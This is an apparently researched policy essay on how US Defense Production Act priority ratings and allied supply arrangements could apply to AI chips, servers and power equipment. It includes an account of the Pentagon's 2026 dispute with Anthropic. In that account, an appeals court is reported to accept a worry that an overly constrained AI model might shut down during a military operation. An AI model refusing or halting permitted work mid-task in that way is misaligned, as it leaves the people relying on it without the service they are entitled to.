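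Priority ratings usually seem to do no harm. William Russell, a GAO director, told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that the Pentagon's suppliers can mostly meet all their orders and so don't have to prioritize (House Committee on Financial Services, *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, 2025). Representative Lisa McClain worried that 300,000 ratings a year were too many, since "if everything is a priority, then nothing is a priority." Russell replied that contractors were used to the ratings and that the important thing was to resolve bottlenecks among smaller suppliers quickly.

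On this account, most ratings are a precaution. While factories have spare capacity, ratings do little harm to other customers, but they also provide little evidence of how well the system would work in a severe shortage.

Some ratings also fail to reach the suppliers who make the parts. Defense and health officials told GAO that companies and the officials' program offices don't always understand how a rating applies down the supply chain. An industry association described a similar problem, which it blamed partly on vendors who don't know they have to pass ratings on.

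### How often do allies get American ratings?

Foreign governments and companies need Commerce's written authorization to place a rated order, so their requests leave a better record. The table combines figures from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *2022 Annual Report* and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2023 Annual Report*:

| Official action | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|
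| Ratings for Canadian military programs | 12 | 12 |
| Ratings for other allied or foreign partners | 3 | 10 |
| Ratings for NATO | None listed | 2 |
| Ratings for American agencies, companies and laboratories | 12 | 12 |
| New or renewed ratings, recipient not given | 12 | 0 |
| Orders changing the sequence of rated work | None listed | 2 |
| Denials | None listed | 2 |
| **Total** | **39** | **40** |

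The increase from 15 to 24 foreign ratings may not be real, because some of the 12 unexplained ratings in 2022 could have gone to foreign buyers. Canada was the largest foreign user in 2023, with half of the foreign ratings.

Many of the requests came from buyers who couldn't get chips. Commerce issued 12 ratings for chip-related problems in 2022 and another 12 in 2023. Three of the 2022 ratings went to foreign companies supporting allied defense partners, and six of the 2023 ratings were for foreign partners or NATO. Officials cautioned that the 2023 figure could be too low because they can't always see every problem in an applicant's supply chain.

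Commerce turned down two requests in 2023, both because a rating would not have solved the applicant's problem. This low number probably makes the system look more generous than it is, because the Pentagon screens foreign military requests first and some weak or inconvenient ones may never reach Commerce.

Even these figures leave out most of what a partner would want to know. They don't identify any country except Canada, and they don't list the goods, the original delivery dates or the time saved. They also don't show whether anything arrived early.

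They also don't separate countries that have a SOSA from those that don't, so they can't show whether signing one improves a country's chances. That would require comparing similar requests from, say, Norway, which has a SOSA, and Poland, which does not.

Twenty-four ratings is very few compared with 300,000, but allies probably benefit from more than those 24. When an ally buys an American weapon through the Pentagon, the Pentagon's own contract would normally already have a rating, so nobody needs to request one separately. The 24 more likely came from cases where a foreign buyer dealt directly with an American company and ran into trouble.

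GAO's figure of 13 ratings for Commerce in seven years seems to conflict with Commerce's count of 79 actions in two. GAO probably counted only the ratings that Commerce placed on its own purchases. The Census Bureau, part of Commerce, placed seven such ratings in fiscal 2019 for network drives, servers and similar items, worth about $14 million in all, according to the Defense Production Act Committee's *Calendar Year 2019 Report to Congress* (2020). In most of the 79 actions, Commerce instead authorized someone else to use a rating.

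Commerce may have stopped publishing these counts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* has no section on the DPAS. It covers topics set by export control law, and the priority system isn't one of them.

### What has the Pentagon obtained from firms abroad?

The Pentagon's requests to firms abroad involve no rating, so they would not appear in any of the totals above.

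The Defense Production Act Committee, a group of 17 federal agencies, must report to Congress every year on subjects such as contingency planning and information sharing between agencies. The law doesn't require it to report the number of requests made to foreign firms.

The committee has also been weak. Russell described it to the subcommittee as "largely dormant." Adam Levin, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, said it appeared never to have had the executive director the law required. Congress later narrowed its reporting to Title I, which has no force abroad.

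No member or witness mentioned the SOSAs at the June 2025 hearing, although Congress was preparing to renew the DPA. In about 80 minutes, members raised shipbuilding, coal power and cryptocurrency.

In 2021, the Congressional Research Service called it "conceivable" that a company in a partner country could benefit from American priority and later fail to fill an American request. It cited no case of this happening, or of a foreign firm moving an American order forward. It suggested that Congress could discourage bad faith by suspending a country's SOSA for a set period after an improper refusal. To do that fairly, officials would need a reliable record of who had asked for what and how each firm had responded.

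The Swedish steelmaker SSAB had not joined a code of conduct, so the case of its armor plate during the Iraq war can't show whether firms keep the promises in one.

The lack of published cases could mean that nobody has used the arrangements, but it doesn't prove that they have failed. A list of urgent requests would reveal to an adversary which parts American forces were short of. A factory might not want its other customers to learn that it had delayed their orders, and officials may settle many problems with a phone call.

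Some openness is possible. During the pandemic, the White House budget office set up a web page with data on DPA ratings after GAO recommended more transparent reporting, according to HSToday. The House bill to renew the DPA would also make agencies report on their strategies for using the law, according to the Congressional Research Service in August 2026. But a strategy would not show how partners had responded to particular requests.

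To judge what a SOSA request achieved, an outsider would need to know the original delivery date, the new date and what the buyer paid for the change. Suppose a Japanese factory delivers 50 connectors in June instead of September after the American buyer covers a $40,000 penalty owed to another customer. The Japanese ministry may have helped by introducing the two companies, but the buyer might have got the same result with an ordinary commercial offer. If the factory had already refused that money and agreed only after the ministry called, more of the earlier delivery could be attributed to the SOSA.

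### Iraq and Afghanistan

The wartime cases that Commerce has described mostly involve American suppliers and forces. In fiscal 2002, Commerce used the DPAS to secure a special ballistic material for the body armor plates of Army and Marine Corps troops, including those in Afghanistan.

The supplier also had orders from police forces and foreign militaries. Commerce officials tried to limit the effect on those customers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, but did not publish how much material the troops received or how long the other customers waited.

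The American priority system was a risk for a foreign army buying that material. The supplier could delay the army's commercial order to make room for the Marines, and the army would have needed an American rating of its own to compete. The case also suggests that officials can limit a rating to what the troops need and leave the rest of the supplier's output for others.

Commerce again reported speeding up defense supplies for Afghanistan and Iraq in 2003. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to the Congress for Fiscal Year 2008* mentions "critical items" for both wars and equipment for recovery from hurricanes and Midwestern floods. It describes the DPAS as supporting American and allied forces abroad but gives no example of an ally's order and no figures for the time saved.

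### The pandemic

COVID-19 was a harder test because so many buyers needed the same things at once. More than ten companies with priority ratings, for example, were trying to buy meltblown fabric, which is used in N95 masks and ventilators.

Suppose a mill makes 100 rolls of this fabric a week, and ten mask makers with equal ratings each need 20 rolls that week. The ratings put all ten ahead of unrated customers, but the mill can meet only half of their combined demand of 200 rolls. In the spring of 2020, officials from the health, defense, commerce and emergency management agencies began meeting to discuss how new ratings would affect suppliers.

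The U.S. government issued an allocation order in April 2020, the only one between fiscal 2018 and 2024. It was meant to stop companies from hoarding medical supplies or sending them abroad. According to GAO, the health department used the order to make two American companies sell it a shipment of imported face masks. The order expired in June 2021.

The DPA couldn't have made a foreign factory produce those masks sooner. It became useful only when American companies had the goods. The order changed who received the masks but didn't increase the world's supply, and other countries had less chance of buying from American distributors.

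American buyers had to compete on price for goods that were still abroad. Representative Warren Davidson, who chaired the 2025 hearing, recalled that contractors pursued the same few suppliers, mostly in China, and bid up the price. China has no SOSA with the United States, and these were ordinary purchases in a very tight market.

The government also gave priority ratings to vaccine contracts, which could have delayed a foreign vaccine maker that bought filters from the same American supplier. The supplier had to fill the rated American orders first if it couldn't fill every order on time, but the rating didn't stop it from exporting spare filters.

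A late shipment of filters could therefore result from a priority rating or from too many customers. The official data can't show which, because agencies don't know whose orders companies delayed. An export ban would have a more visible effect, since it would stop the foreign maker from receiving filters even when the supplier had enough for everyone.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used another DPA tool, a voluntary agreement, so that companies could coordinate the distribution of protective equipment, but Russell testified that the agency had struggled to set it up in time to make a meaningful difference. Codes of conduct could have the same weakness if a ministry waits until a crisis to recruit firms, because it will be asking them to join when they are busiest.

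### Ukraine

The United States used the DPA to replace ammunition and other equipment it had sent to Ukraine. Russell told the subcommittee that agencies had used both priority ratings and Title III, which funds new production capacity. Title III money can pay for machinery or help a company add another shift.

Title III investment in missiles and munitions was mainly meant to rebuild American stocks through American factories. GAO counted $247 million of it from fiscal 2018 to 2024. Title III spending of all kinds went to at least 182 companies, five in Canada and the rest in the United States.

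Some of the clearest evidence that the DPA saves time comes from Title III funding. One company told GAO that finding a source for an engine part would have taken more than twice as long without it. There is no comparable figure for a priority rating or a SOSA request. The funding did not end the shortage. President Trump still cited limited munitions capacity in June 2026 when he cleared the way for manufacturers to coordinate production.

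A rating can speed up the production of weapons, but it doesn't determine which country receives them. Suppose an American plant makes ten interceptors a month under a Pentagon contract, with the first 40 due to go to Norway and the next 40 to Ukraine. A rating on the rocket motors could help the plant keep to its schedule, which would benefit both countries. If Washington then decides to send the first 40 to Ukraine instead, Norway waits four months longer, even though the plant is working at the same speed.

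In this example, a political decision about arms deliveries delays Norway's missiles. Norway's SOSA would not prevent that decision. Norway could ask for consultations but could not demand the missiles.

### Small requests and general shortages

The American system seems best suited to narrow problems, where officials can identify a few urgent orders and the suppliers that can fill them. In fiscal 2022, for example, Commerce issued three ratings to American companies that needed paper for that year's elections. The Biden administration also used the DPA to make suppliers serve infant formula manufacturers before other customers.

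Small requests can also be practical when a product is scarce everywhere. Commerce approved 24 chip-related ratings in 2022 and 2023, at least nine of them for foreign partners or NATO. It could do so without reorganizing the chip industry because so few buyers were asking. If thousands of companies had received the same rating, many would still have been waiting despite their priority, as the mask makers were.

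Commerce could put those foreign orders ahead of others because the suppliers were in the United States. No published case shows how well a foreign firm keeps its voluntary promise when its other customers need the goods just as urgently.

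## Could they cover AI chips and data center equipment?

These arrangements could cover AI chips and data center equipment bought for an approved defense or energy program. The Army could easily get a priority rating on servers for its own use. A private AI lab that wanted the same servers for its commercial products would need special permission. Neither rating would bind the factories in Taiwan and South Korea that make the most important parts.

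A rating can still affect where some of those factories' output goes, because American companies design many of the chips and buy them from the factories. A rated order placed with one of these companies can determine which of its customers gets the finished chips first.

### Which programs fit AI hardware?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) defines national defense to include military and energy production and "any directly related activity," according to the Federal Register's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024). The definition doesn't mention AI, but a government lawyer could argue that building a data center for a company that supplies the Pentagon is directly related to military production.

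A buyer also needs an approved program. CustomsMobile's *Schedule I to Part 700*, a copy of the Commerce Department's list from January 2026, contains 50 programs. None is specifically for AI, chips or data centers, so each purchase has to fit a program that officials created for something else. Commerce gives most programs only a short name, which leaves room for argument about some of these matches:

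| Equipment | Use | Most likely program |
|---|---|---|
| AI processors and servers | A military system | A7, electronic and communications equipment |
| AI processors and servers | A nuclear weapons laboratory | E2, atomic energy operations |
| Lithography machine | A chip plant with a defense contract | B8, production equipment for defense contractors |
| Industrial robot | A missile factory | B8, or B9 if the government owns the robot |
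| Transformer | A power station | F3, energy construction, repair and maintenance |
| Any of these | A private AI data center | None by name, but possibly H5, H6 or H8 |

H5 covers private domestic production, H6 covers private domestic construction, and H8 covers "designated programs." A buyer needs Commerce's written authorization to use any of them, and the work must promote the national defense, even though the names seem broad enough for almost any factory or data center.

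Another possibility is N7, the program for protecting and restoring critical infrastructure. If a storm destroyed the transformers at a data center that hospitals depend on, replacements would fit N7 well. A new data center for training AI models would be harder to justify, because it neither protects nor restores existing infrastructure.

The government could settle the question by approving a program for AI. The Secretary of Homeland Security could make the necessary finding for civilian data centers, and the Secretary of Defense could do so for military ones. That would let more AI orders go ahead of unrated work, but they could also interfere with military production, because all approved programs have equal status.

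Suppose, for example, that a plant makes ten large transformers a month and has accepted DO orders from data center builders for all of its output until June. A naval shipyard then places a DO order for two transformers, due in March. The plant must refuse the March date because meeting it would delay orders with the same rating. The Pentagon could solve the problem with a DX rating, but it reserves those for very few programs, so it would have good reason to oppose a broad AI program.

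### Does it matter who is buying?

Whether these arrangements cover AI chips and data center equipment often depends more on who is buying than on the hardware. Suppose an American plant makes 100 AI servers a month and has sold all of June's output to cloud companies.

If the Army orders 20 servers with a DO rating, the plant has to postpone 20 servers for cloud companies. This is the easiest case because such orders are routine and the priority power already covers software and IT services (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*).

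An AI lab with a defense contract has a weaker claim. It might need 20 servers to run models for the Pentagon and another 60 for its commercial customers. The Pentagon routinely rates its contracts, so the lab would probably have a rating to pass on to its server supplier, but it couldn't use that rating for the 60 commercial servers.

A rating may not cover even the other 20 servers. A contractor can pass its rating on to suppliers of parts that go into the product, such as connectors in a radar. But a lab keeps its servers for years, so they are more like factory machinery, and a contractor needs specific permission to use its rating for that. Officials would also want to know what the servers will do when the Pentagon isn't using them. If they spend half their time on commercial work, the lab may need only ten for its defense contract.

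Defense contracts also justify only a small amount of hardware. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If Anthropic had spent the full $200 million on TSMC chips, the purchase would have equaled about 0.5 percent of TSMC's sales in the second quarter of 2026.

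A lab without a defense contract would have to persuade Commerce to authorize a rating. Commerce has helped civilian buyers before, such as companies that needed paper for elections, but those buyers wanted a limited quantity for a specific purpose. An AI lab that wanted tens of thousands of processors to train a better model would be asking for much more.

An AI lab that asked for a priority rating would also be asking the government to favor it over its competitors. Officials might see a national interest in helping an American lab stay ahead of a Chinese one, but the same processors would help it beat other American labs. A rating would also save the lab money, since suppliers can't charge more for rated orders. If other buyers were paying a large premium for early delivery, every lab in the country would have a reason to apply.

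An allied army's order for servers could take priority over an American AI lab's. The approved programs include the direct defense needs of foreign governments and, separately, foreign critical infrastructure. If Norway's forces obtained a priority rating for an order of 20 air-defense servers, an American plant would have to fill it before an earlier, unrated order from a California lab.

### Power equipment has an easier route

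A data center's power supply could qualify even if its processors don't. The Secretary of Energy can approve programs for "energy production and construction, distribution and use," according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. A gas turbine or grid transformer fits that description. A utility that supplies an AI data center might therefore get a rating for its equipment when the data center's owner can't.

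If the word "use" covered the data center too, just because it uses a great deal of electricity, then an aluminum smelter and almost every other factory in the country would also qualify as energy programs. The separate power to "maximize domestic energy supplies," which doesn't expire with the rest of the DPA, is even harder to apply to servers, because they add to demand for electricity rather than supply.

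The Trump administration has recently put DPA money into energy. In April 2026, the president declared that natural gas transmission, processing and storage were essential to national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that a project to carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York received DPA funds in October.

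The April declaration invoked Title III, which provides funding, not the priority powers in Title I. The funding may help a pipeline company afford a compressor, but it doesn't move the company's order up the manufacturer's queue.

A rating also wouldn't help a utility in Virginia that ordered a transformer from a South Korean plant. The Security of Supply Arrangement (SOSA) with South Korea probably wouldn't either, because the utility isn't filling a Pentagon order.

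### Following an AI processor across borders

Suppose the Pentagon places a DO order for 6,000 AI processors with an American company that designs chips but has no factories. A plant in Taiwan makes the chips on silicon wafers, each of which yields 60 working chips. A South Korean plant supplies high-bandwidth memory, which comes in stacks of memory chips, and a second Taiwanese plant packages each processor with eight stacks. The finished processors go to a server maker in Texas and then to a military data center in Virginia.

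The order therefore needs 100 wafers and 48,000 memory stacks. The rating has a different effect at each step:

| Step | Place | Does the rating bind the company? | Other help for the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and sale | United States | Yes | Not needed |
| Wafers | Taiwan | No | Contract or informal request |
| Memory | South Korea | No | Contract or SOSA request |
| Packaging | Taiwan | No | Contract or informal request |
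| Server assembly | United States | Yes | Not needed |
| Installation | United States | Yes | Not needed |

The rating works best if the chip company already has finished processors in an American warehouse. If 6,000 of them are due to ship to a cloud company, the chip company must send them to the Pentagon instead, and no foreign government or manufacturer has to agree.

A rated order also works quite well if the company has a steady supply on the way. For example, the Taiwanese plant might already be under contract to make 1,000 wafers a month for the company, enough for 60,000 processors. The company could give the Pentagon the first 6,000 and make its other customers wait about three days longer. The plant wouldn't change its schedule, and its managers might not even know about the order.

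A rating can't bind a foreign factory, but it does bind an American company that buys from that factory. Because American customers account for most of TSMC's revenue, the US government could redirect a large share of the company's output without asking Taiwan for anything.

Some of the customers who wait longer would be foreign. If a Japanese cloud company had ordered processors from the same American designer, its order could be delayed too. Japan's SOSA wouldn't protect the company, because it is a private buyer.

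Redirecting existing supplies would not be enough if the Pentagon wanted 120,000 processors in a month and the American company was due to receive only 60,000. The other 60,000 would require another 1,000 wafers from the plant in Taiwan, which may have promised them to someone else. The Pentagon would then need the plant's cooperation, but it has no agreed procedure for requesting this because Taiwan has no SOSA.

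Extra wafers would also be useless without extra memory. If only 40,000 of the 48,000 memory stacks for the original order arrived on time, the packaging plant could complete 5,000 processors, and the other 1,000 would have to wait. A buyer that gains priority at one plant may just have its chips wait at another, because the whole order can't arrive early unless the slowest supplier speeds up.

### Could the Pentagon ask South Korea for the memory?

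The Pentagon could request faster delivery of the memory under its SOSA with South Korea, because the processors are for a military data center. But if that arrangement excludes generally available commercial products, as others do, South Korea's defense ministry could argue that memory sold to many chip companies doesn't qualify.

The Pentagon could answer that only three companies make high-bandwidth memory and that buyers can't readily buy it from a distributor. Both arguments are reasonable. The exclusion would be a bigger problem for standard memory chips and network switches, which a data center also needs in large numbers.

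A private lab's order would be even harder to fit under these arrangements. The Department of War offers to request priority when American defense requirements make it necessary. That could cover the hardware a lab needs for a Pentagon contract, but probably not the rest of its data center.

Lithography machines raise a similar problem. The Pentagon has an agreed way to ask the Netherlands for help getting an ASML machine sooner, but it doesn't normally buy these machines. The buyer would be a chipmaker, which might use the machine to make a few military chips and many commercial ones. The Dutch ministry could reasonably question whether this was a defense order.

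In return, if the Korean memory plant needed American chipmaking tools to expand, Commerce could consider a rating for those tools under its program for production and construction in foreign nations. The rating would get the plant its tools sooner, which might speed up memory deliveries to the American buyer. It would still require a defense justification, because Commerce lists the program under military assistance.

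### Foreign-owned plants in the United States

The Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS) applies to any plant in the United States, regardless of who owns it, so TSMC's factory in Arizona has the same duty to accept a rated order as an American-owned one.

Suppose the Arizona factory makes 10,000 wafers a month, all for commercial customers. The Pentagon's order for 6,000 processors would take 100 wafers, or 1 percent of a month's output, and few customers would notice. An AI company that wanted 1.2 million processors would need 20,000 wafers, or two months of the factory's output. An order that large would come close to an allocation, since it would leave nothing for anyone else.

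Priority orders in Arizona would probably displace the American chip designers that supply the country's AI labs and cloud companies. Such orders would increase the country's total supply of chips only if they displaced a foreign customer.

TSMC's Arizona site makes 4-nanometer chips, so for now TSMC could refuse an order for 3-nanometer chips on the grounds that the site doesn't supply them.

An order for a new 4-nanometer design would be less clear. TSMC might say it has never made that chip. The government could reply that TSMC sells a manufacturing service and normally makes chips to other companies' designs. The government's argument seems stronger, but a rating can't eliminate the time needed to prepare a factory for a new design.

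The rating also wouldn't bind TSMC's headquarters, so the US government couldn't order it to send engineers or spare parts from Taiwan to the Arizona factory. The factory would still depend on Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. If the finished wafers had to go to Taiwan for packaging, one of the last steps, the rating would no longer apply once they left the United States.

TSMC's Arizona plants will give the United States more direct control as they grow, but a government facing a shortage in 2027 could use only the factories that were open by then.

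### Renting computing power instead of buying chips

A buyer with an urgent need might do better to take over existing computing power. The DPA covers services as well as goods, so a cloud company that rents out processors in the United States would normally have to accept a rated order for the same service, even if private customers had reserved all of its machines.

If a cloud company has 50,000 processors in use and the Pentagon needs 2,000 of them for three months, the company can reassign that 4 percent of its capacity within days, without waiting for wafers from Taiwan or memory from South Korea. Some private customers would lose access, and the DPA's liability shield should protect the company from their claims.

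This route could also help an AI lab with a rated defense contract. Servers the lab buys seem to count as production equipment, but rented computing time is a service the lab uses up while doing the Pentagon's work. The lab could probably pass its rating on to the provider of that time without special permission, as long as it ordered no more than the contract required.

An AI lab that had never rented out its machines could refuse a rated order from the Pentagon for time in a data center it used only for research, relying on the DPAS exemption for items made only for a company's own use. But if it sold access to its models to the public, it couldn't use that exemption to refuse a rated order for the same access.

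The government could go further with an allocation order and reserve, say, 20 percent of the country's commercial AI computing for defense. It rationed copper and aluminum this way during the Korean War, but Rozenshtein notes that it has barely used the allocation power since. Officials would probably also have to make the findings that the DPA requires for controlling a civilian market.

For an AI leader, this may be the most useful part of the law. The more AI hardware it has already installed at home, the less its government depends on foreign factories in the first months of a crisis. But taking over existing machines doesn't add to the national total, so a leader that needed more computing power than it had would still have to buy chips from abroad.

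### The threat against Anthropic

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to change Anthropic's terms for serving the Pentagon. American defense and intelligence agencies had used the company's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for defense users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

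Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and bar it from defense work, or it might use the DPA to compel the company to provide its services without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

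The government had used the DPA on AI companies before. A Biden administration order, since rescinded, used Title VII to make them report on their training work and safety test results. Rozenshtein wrote the day after the meeting that Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I. That would have been far more forceful than requiring information.

Rozenshtein distinguished three things the government might demand. It could ask for priority access to the same service other customers use, which is well within its power. It could ask for the existing model without the contractual restrictions. Or it could order Anthropic to retrain the model to remove certain safeguards.

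The second demand was probably the real one, and lawyers could argue either side. The government could say that Claude without the restrictions is the same product on different terms. The court record gives this argument some support, because the restrictions were purely contractual and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems.

Anthropic could argue it had never sold Claude to anyone for those two uses, so the government was demanding a new product. The DPAS also lets a supplier refuse a buyer that won't meet its regular terms of sale, and the restrictions had been in the Pentagon's terms from the start. But Commerce can override both grounds for refusal. Rozenshtein thought the DPA's very broad language on allocation gave the government a slight advantage.

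Forced retraining would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and Rozenshtein doubted that the DPA clearly lets the government order a company to make something it doesn't already supply. Some federal agencies have claimed this power, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest court, has argued that Congress would have needed to grant it plainly. Retraining could also raise free speech questions if courts treat decisions about how to train a model as expression.

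The same uncertainty could affect hardware. If the government ordered an American chipmaker to produce an AI processor unlike anything in its catalog, the chipmaker could raise the objection Baker describes. It would have much less basis for objecting to an order for a processor it already sells.

The Pentagon never tested these arguments. By February 27, the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat, according to Lawfare. President Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

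Anthropic challenged both designations in court. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation.

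On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Both cases are about the designations, so they do not settle whether the DPA could force an AI company to change its terms or its model.

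## Would partners honor a priority request in an AI crisis?

Partners would probably honor a small priority request in most crises, because they would lose little by agreeing and would stay on good terms with Washington. They would be much less willing to give up half a plant's output for two years. In an industrial explosion, even a friendly government might refuse, because it could not rely on promises from the United States while American industry was rapidly outgrowing its own.

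### When does it pay to agree?

A partner has good reason to comply when:

**payment + expected future help > cost of displaced customers + its own unmet need**

"Payment" here means anything above the normal price. The cost of displaced customers includes penalties for late delivery and profit lost when those customers later order elsewhere. "Unmet need" is the harm to the partner's own forces or industries if they wanted the same goods.

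The future help a partner can expect to gain by agreeing to a request is the value of that help multiplied by how much agreeing raises the chance of getting it. If the United States would help anyway, or would never help, agreeing gains the partner no additional help.

The table applies the condition to two requests, using invented numbers. One is for 50 connectors from the Japanese factory in the earlier example. The other is for half the output, for two years, of a memory chip plant that sells $1 billion of chips a year.

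| | 50 connectors | Half a plant for two years |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for late delivery | $40,000 | $200 million |
| Lost future business | $30,000 | $600 million |
| Partner's own unmet need | $0 | $900 million |
| Payment above the normal price | $40,000 | $300 million |
| **Gap that future help must fill** | **$30,000** | **$1.4 billion** |
| Value of American help, if it comes | $1 million | $5 billion |
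| Necessary increase in the chance of getting it | 3 percentage points | 28 percentage points |

Japan's defense ministry might easily believe that doing the United States a favor today raises its chance of getting one in return by 3 percentage points. Few governments would believe that one agreement raises their chance of American help by 28 percentage points, especially if they already have a defense treaty with the United States.

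The large request is harder to honor partly because costs grow faster than the size of the order. A robot maker that waits an extra week for connectors will probably forgive the factory, but a customer that loses its memory supply for two years has to find another supplier. The buyer could make up the difference with money alone by paying 2.7 times the normal price. An AI company in a hurry might pay that, but a government that needs the chips for its own air defenses may refuse to sell at any price.

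The condition treats the partner as a single decision-maker, but the payment goes to the factory and future help goes mainly to the government. In the connector example, Japan as a whole may gain while the factory loses $30,000. The ministry would have to persuade the factory to accept that loss, or the American buyer would have to raise its offer to $70,000.

### How often do states keep promises to allies?

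In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) found that states honored their alliance commitments 74.5 percent of the time between 1816 and 1945. Earlier studies had suggested that states fought beside their allies only about a quarter of the time. The estimates differ because Leeds, Long and Mitchell checked what each treaty required, and many treaties applied only to certain enemies or regions, or didn't oblige anyone to fight.

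Later estimates are lower. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended the period to 2003 and found that states fulfilled half of all alliance commitments and 41 percent of those in defense pacts, according to Storm's *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023), a report for the Norwegian Defense Research Establishment. For defense pacts after 1945, the rate was about 14 percent, or six cases out of 43. In the newest estimate, from *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* by Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliance commitments that wars triggered over 200 years. They also found lower reliability after the Second World War, particularly in alliances of several countries, but traced that result to a few closely related cases.

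These rates are weak evidence of whether a Dutch or Korean factory would deliver early. They cover only alliances tested by war, which were 19 percent of those active between 1945 and 2003, so they leave out any alliance that deterred every attack. They also count a promise as kept only if the ally joined the fighting. Supplying arms doesn't count, and a priority delivery is the same kind of help.

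The American record shows how misleading the method can be. In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, the United States fulfilled none of its alliance commitments after 1945, but Storm found only five real tests of those commitments in that period. Two came from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, both of which the United States had promised to defend.

Delivering connectors is a much smaller commitment than going to war, so partners would probably agree to small requests more often than these figures suggest. But SOSAs, unlike alliance treaties, are not binding, and that matters more for larger requests.

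Research on why states break their promises is more useful here. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that changes in a state's power or in the way it makes policy strongly predicted broken commitments between 1816 and 1944. Major powers and non-democracies were also more likely to break them. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* disputes the finding about democracies and attributes reliability to strategic circumstances and opportunities to back out. On either account, a partner should ask whether the United States would still have reason to return the favor later.

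### A short war with a shared threat

In a war, the partner's own unmet need rises first. If Japan's forces need the same connectors for their radars, and going without would cost them the equivalent of $800,000, the gap in the connector example grows from $30,000 to $830,000. To break even, Japan would need agreeing to raise the chance of a $1 million favor by 83 percentage points.

American help also becomes more valuable in a war. If it is worth $10 million instead of $1 million, the necessary increase falls to about 8 points. The partner's decision then depends on whether the United States has anything to send. The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) reported in June that the war with Iran had strained American munitions reserves, including interceptor missiles. A partner hoping for interceptors in return for radar parts would have to take that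 into account.

The end use of the goods also matters. If the connectors are for an American radar that protects Japanese cities, delivering them meets part of Japan's own defense needs. The same is true of AI processors for a joint air-defense network, but not of processors that a private lab in California wants to use to train its next model.

Partners would probably help less in a war they saw as Washington's own choice. ISSF's *Article Review 112 on Divided Priorities* discusses research on the Vietnam War arguing that most allies give little material support to their patron's interventions because they fear a costly campaign will leave the patron unable to defend them. A partner with that fear would want to keep its connectors and expect less in return for them.

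A request-by-request system could cope with a short war if officials ranked the requests by urgency. A ministry that can settle five requests a day would need 40 working days to clear 200, and the war might be over by then. But it could settle the 20 most urgent in the first four days. Most useful requests would be for finished or nearly finished goods, because factories would have little time to make anything from scratch.

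### A long race without a war

A race between the United States and China could last for years without any fighting. The losses from displaced customers would then matter most, because they would grow each month.

If a plant makes 100 chipmaking machines a month and gives ten of them to American priority orders for three years, its other customers receive 360 fewer machines and end up about four months further behind. A customer might accept one delay of a few days in a national emergency, but a permanent disadvantage would give it a reason to leave.

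China could also discourage cooperation by offering the plant more money for the same machines, or by retaliating against the partner's companies as it did in the Nexperia dispute. The partner's government would have fewer ways to compel the plant, because most of its emergency powers depend on a war or a declared crisis.

However, partners would have more to bargain with. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that countries such as the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan should use as leverage the United States' need for their help to beat China. It does not claim to know which country will develop superintelligence first, or which would win the industrial explosion that followed. The United States will need its allies' factories more if China has more factories.

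In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, Leicht suggests a similar exchange, in which a middle power contributes something strategically important in return for access to leading AI models and a place in the supply chain for computing power. The contribution has to be valuable enough that the stronger country can't exploit the middle power's dependence. Under the condition above, this exchange would replace uncertain future help with an agreed supply of AI services.

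The United States could also offer allies AI chips in return for their help. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends exporting AI chips aggressively to allies even though supply is tight, because American AI companies need data center capacity abroad. A Dutch or Japanese government that receives chips this year has less reason to worry about whether the United States will return the favor in five years.

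Officials could process priority requests during a long AI race, but relying on repeated requests would work poorly. Governments and the supplier would have to argue each time about which customers should wait, and the plant would have no reason to expand. A three-year contract for ten machines a month would settle the order of delivery once and might help pay for another production line.

### An industrial explosion

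An industrial explosion would change every term in the condition, and would probably do the most damage to the value of future help.

Demand would grow first, and humanoid robots give an idea of how quickly a new industry can grow. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that companies made roughly 16,000 of them in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. If an AI leader's orders at a foreign plant grew that fast while the plant doubled its own output every year, the leader's share of that output would rise from 10 percent to 80 percent in three years, leaving 20 percent for all other customers.

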